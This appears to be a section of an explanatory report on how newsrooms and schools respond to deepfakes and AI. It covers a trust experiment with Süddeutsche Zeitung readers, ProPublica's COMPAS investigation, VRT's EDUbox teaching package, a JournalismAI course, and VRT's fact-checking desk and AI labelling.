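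Lower trust does not always drive people away from the news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. About half took a quiz that asked them to find the AI-generated image in three pairs of pictures. The others had to name the countries where photographers had taken similar pictures. The quiz takers got 28% of the answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

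The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets, including the *Süddeutsche*, by about 0.05. Campante and colleagues reported a fall in trust of 0.1 in the abstract of an earlier working paper. Yet these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was about one percentage point higher, which meant a third fewer cancellations.

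Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a newspaper that can check its material becomes more valuable as other sources become less reliable, even to readers who trust it slightly less than before. The effect on concern did not last, since a survey of another sample a year later found no difference. About 94% of the people who took the quizzes already subscribed, so they had a newspaper to turn to when they felt unsure. The experiment provides little evidence about people who do not trust any news organisation.

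## Training journalists and teaching pupils

Van de Weghe wanted journalists and pupils to learn how AI works, as well as how to recognise a fake. In his 2019 interview with nexxworks, he asked newsrooms to investigate the algorithms that affect people's lives, to use AI to check facts faster and find footage in their archives, and to watch for bias. He recommended that schools teach both the good and the bad sides of AI.

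### Journalists as "algorithm detectives"

"Newsrooms need algorithmic accountability reporting," Van de Weghe told nexxworks. Reporters who do this investigate an automated system much as they would a public official, finding out what it decides, whom it harms and who is responsible for it. His models were The Markup, a news site about the effects of technology on society, and ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. He remembered a project that had exposed algorithms that set higher bail for people of colour.

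He was probably thinking of ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS did not set bail amounts, though judges could look at the scores when deciding whom to release. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Researchers later proved that when rearrest rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score cannot both mean the same risk for each group and produce the same error rates. An algorithm detective therefore needs court records and some knowledge of statistics, and must also decide which errors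 matter most.

This kind of reporting builds knowledge that a verification desk can use, though it will not stop a fake video. A reporter who understands training data will see why a detector trained on last year's fakes misses newer ones.

Other speakers at the EBU's January 2020 seminar, where Van de Weghe gave a keynote, described how broadcasters make their archives searchable. RTS, the French-language Swiss broadcaster, made progress when it began extracting information from picture and sound, partly with face recognition. Its German-language counterpart, SRF, used software to transcribe speech and cut the error rate from 23% to 3% by adding 230 words to the program's dictionary. A searchable archive also helps with verification, because an editor can quickly find the full recording behind a misleading clip. Van de Weghe's warning about bias also applies to archive search, since a tool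 that is worse at recognising some groups' faces will leave those people out of its results.

### Preparing broadcasters

The best account of his keynote is in the EBU's summary of the seminar (2020), which gives his ideas but perhaps not his exact words, since the EBU advises readers to check with the speakers before quoting them. According to the summary, public broadcasters had to prepare for deepfakes, build resilience and "inoculate society against them". About 18,000 deepfake videos were in circulation that month. Few were high-profile political fakes, but deepfakes were already doing harm.

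In psychology, inoculation means showing people a weakened example of a misleading technique and explaining how it works, so that they recognise it later. Van de Weghe may have meant this method or just a better-informed public. The difference matters because practical tips improved discernment in the experiments, but a general warning did not.

He also thought technology platforms should make tools for detecting synthetic media as accessible as tools for creating it. Free detectors now exist, but they raise so many false alarms that access alone is not much help. The title of Van de Weghe's talk referred to "an opportunity", which the EBU's summary does not explain. He may have meant the good uses of synthetic media he had described to nexxworks, or the chance for broadcasters to become the place people turn to when they doubt a video.

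On 25 March 2020 he led an online workshop that the EBU organised with VRT. EBU's *Fake News and Deepfakes Micro-workshop* (2020) describes 13 short presentations and several discussions among researchers and journalists from organisations such as the BBC, Al Jazeera, the news agency AFP and Witness. The participants wanted:

- training resources for both editorial and technical work
- a shared collection of tools
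- agreed measures for testing those tools
- more exchange of good practice, and possibly of code and data

These were the group's conclusions, so they cannot all count as his advice. The group was right to ask for agreed measures, because detectors later did badly outside their developers' own tests. Its request for training resources suggests that the instructional material he had planned at Stanford was not yet available to the newsrooms that needed it.

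### The EDUbox

For schools, Van de Weghe pointed to an AI teaching package from his employer, VRT, in which pupils could play with neural networks and facial recognition. It is part of the EDUbox series, which *Mini EDUbox about ... EDUbox* (VRT, 2023) describes as free material for secondary schools. Pupils work in small groups with files that contain theory, exercises and assignments, and link to videos and digital tools. Journalists and scientists explain difficult ideas in the videos, and teachers get a manual. The series began as a physical box, and VRT set out to digitise it fully when the pandemic created a need for online lessons. The AI package is available in Dutch and English.

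Exercises like these can show pupils how AI systems learn, which a warning cannot do. A pupil who trains a small neural network on pictures sees that it learns patterns from examples, and that poor examples lead to poor answers. The pupil can then understand how a deepfake generator learns somebody's face, and why facial recognition can fail on people whose faces were rare in its training data.

The contents have changed since 2019. *EDUbox AI*, a notice from the Flemish-Dutch anti-disinformation network BENEDMO, lists deepfakes, biased algorithms, privacy, copyright and the effects of AI on work and education as topics. Pupils also try out generative AI, learn to write a good prompt and discuss ethical dilemmas.

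The most detailed figures on its use come from *EDUbox VRT* (Vandromme, 2024), a Flemish Parliament member's written question, which the media minister answered with data from VRT. VRT updated the AI package in November 2023 to cover generative AI and was working on another update a year later. It had updated its separate EDUbox on fake news with material on deepfakes in May 2023, three and a half years after Van de Weghe's interview. VRT considers the AI package more suitable for the second and third stages of secondary school, from about age 14, because it requires some mathematics. The fake news package suits a wider range of ages, so it may be better for teaching younger pupils about deepfakes.

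VRT does not know how many pupils it reaches, so it estimates the number from website visits and downloads. The AI package's website had 5,151 visits in the 2023–2024 school year, compared with 1,787 unique visitors the year before. VRT assumes that four pupils share a screen, which gives about 20,600 pupils. Elsewhere in the same answer, it assumes groups of 20, which would give about 103,000. Teachers had also downloaded the printable version 1,102 times over the years, and VRT counts each download as a class of 20, although some teachers who download a lesson never teach it. The figure that relies least on assumptions is the 3,065 people who opened the individual video lesson on YouTube that year.

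None of these figures measures what pupils learned. VRT also surveyed teachers in 2023–2024, and 188 completed the questionnaire. On average, they rated the EDUboxes they had used 4.01 out of 5. 89% agreed that the series helped pupils understand what was happening in the world, and 74% that it made pupils realise there are different ways of looking at things. These opinions are encouraging, but they come from teachers who chose to answer, and most of the results are about the whole series.

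To find out whether the AI package improves discernment, researchers would have to give the same test to pupils who had used it and similar pupils who had not, as in the experiment in Bihar. No such evaluation seems to exist. Researchers could run one in a few dozen Flemish schools, with some using the package in one school term, the rest using it in the next, and all pupils taking the test in between.

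### A 35-minute course for journalists

VRT News also helped JournalismAI, a project at the London School of Economics (LSE), produce a free online course for journalists. In a 2019 JournalismAI survey of news organisations, most respondents had said their staff urgently needed training in AI. The LSE announced the course in May 2020, with support from the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for the news industry. It was available in 17 languages and offered a certificate on completion.

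Google News Initiative's *Introduction to Machine Learning* lists seven lessons for beginners, which take 35 minutes in total, and a closing quiz. The lessons cover:

- how machine learning relates to AI
- the different approaches to it
- when it might solve a problem
- how a machine learns, step by step
- how it is entering journalism and everyday life
- what bias is and how to avoid it
- what may come next

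This is close to what Van de Weghe thought journalists should know, but none of the lessons covers deepfakes or verification. Each lesson takes about five minutes, so it can only introduce its subject. A reporter who finished the course would understand what a detector's training data is, but could not yet investigate a system like COMPAS.

JournalismAI's *Training* describes a second, more advanced course, *Hands-on Machine Learning*, which launched in December 2020 and taught journalists to train a model that classifies images in large collections. The course's partner was Texty, a Ukrainian data journalism agency that had used machine learning on satellite pictures to find illegal amber mines.

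No record shows whether Van de Weghe took part in the first course. In its announcement, the LSE thanks the Quartz AI Studio, Jarno Koponen of the Finnish broadcaster Yle, and Nick Diakopoulos, an expert on algorithms in the news. Peretti, in *Helping journalists understand the power of machine learning*, credits VRT News as a partner. Neither mentions Van de Weghe. He may have advised his colleagues, but it would be wrong to credit him with the course.

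In December, about seven months after the course launched, Dieudonné (2020) reported in *When newsrooms collaborate with AI* that more than 62,000 journalists had taken it. Dieudonné, who worked for Google, did not say how many had finished, and there seems to be no published study of whether the course changed how they worked.

According to *genAI in de journalistiek* (2024), a survey from Belgium, half of journalists had used generative AI for news reporting, and half of those used it at least weekly, mainly for text. Many did not fully know their profession's ethical guidelines on its use.

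### The first hours of a suspicious video

Training prepares a newsroom over months or years, but an editor who receives a suspicious video has to decide what to do the same day. Van de Weghe's documented advice barely covers such decisions. He was due to discuss them on the SXSW panel in Austin, but the pandemic prevented this.

Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (2019) offered more practical advice six days after his nexxworks interview. In it, the researchers John Bowers, Tim Hwang and Jonathan Zittrain argued that the threat was real but "broadly overstated". They said propagandists could get similar results with text and crude edits, and many people who fell for conspiracy theories wanted them to be true. Van de Weghe said much the same about confirmation bias but found it more alarming. Bowers and his colleagues thought it meant that better fakes would have less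 effect, because these people already believed crude ones.

They worried more about delay. A careful newsroom says nothing until it is certain, so less careful websites can control the story during the first hours. The first of their three recommendations was to work more closely with researchers who build detection tools, perhaps through a hotline where experts check suspicious material almost immediately. Sam Gregory later described a similar service for journalists.

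Bowers and colleagues' second recommendation was to report on the check while it is still going on, as a newspaper liveblogs an election. A newsroom could then respond early without pretending to know the answer. But the coverage could also draw attention to a fake that hardly anyone has seen, and other people may quote an early guess as a verdict. They thought this approach might be most necessary for elaborate, high-profile fakes, and for those the benefits probably outweigh the risks.

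The third recommendation was that journalists keep looking at context, including how a video first appeared online, whether a coordinated campaign is spreading it and whether other footage shows the same event. Social media platforms often hold the data that would answer these questions, so the researchers asked them to share more of it. Van de Weghe, by contrast, asked the platforms for detection tools.

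### VRT in 2026

VRT NWS now has a fact-checking desk. According to an account VRT updated in April 2026, its news department has published fact-checks since 2020, and the desk verifies images partly through open-source investigation, which uses publicly available material. The desk belongs to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose members must meet shared standards. There is no documented link between Van de Weghe and the desk's creation or the broadcaster's other measures described here.

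The desk's journalists also teach on Instagram and TikTok, where they examine doubtful pictures and videos and show viewers how to check them. Anyone unsure about an item can contact the desk. But the effects of these short videos may fade as quickly as those of the short lessons tested in experiments, and VRT's account includes no measure of how well people check things afterwards.

VRT also has rules for its own use of AI. VRT (2026) announced in April that it would show a label on air whenever it had used AI to create or change people, objects or events and viewers might mistake the result for reality. The commercial broadcaster Play worked with VRT on the label, and VTM, another commercial channel, was to adopt it too. The broadcasters aimed to have the same system by August. Such a label would have helped viewers of the fake Trump video, although somebody could still have cropped it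 out before reposting the clip.

The label makes it harder to judge Van de Weghe's suggestion that newsrooms could use synthetic media to correct a reporter's slips. VRT's *Van AI tot gevoelige verhalen* describes a very similar case discussed by the council that interprets the broadcaster's programme charter, in which an actor in the soap opera *Thuis* says the wrong name. The council compared replacing that word with generating new scenes for a sick actor. Generating scenes raises harder questions about consent and about what viewers think they are seeing, because the actor never gave that performance.

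Even a small correction made with a faked voice is delicate in a news report. Unlike soap opera viewers, who know the words are scripted, news viewers expect the reporter to have said what they hear. If a newsroom silently replaces a figure, it also hides the mistake. An on-screen correction would be almost as easy and would not require faking a colleague's voice.

VRT NWS also shares its checking work with Dutch colleagues through BENEDMO, one of 15 hubs in the European Digital Media Observatory. The same misleading pictures and videos often circulate in Flanders and the Netherlands because the two share a language. VRT's *BENEDMO brengt Vlaamse en Nederlandse redacties samen tegen desinformatie* describes how VRT NWS works with Pointer, the investigative desk of the Dutch public broadcaster KRO-NCRV. The two newsrooms regularly discuss what is going on in each country. When a question matters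 to both audiences, they divide the research, agree when to publish and each report the results through their own channels. Luc van Bakel, who leads investigations and fact-checking at VRT NWS, says it makes no sense for both to investigate the same photo separately.

The network also includes academics and media literacy organisations, so a journalist who keeps running into the same question can pass it to researchers. The 2020 workshop and the Nieman Lab essay had called for similar cooperation. BENEDMO also offers a practical way to fill the gap in the evidence on the EDUbox, since it already brings together the broadcaster that makes the lessons and researchers who could test them.
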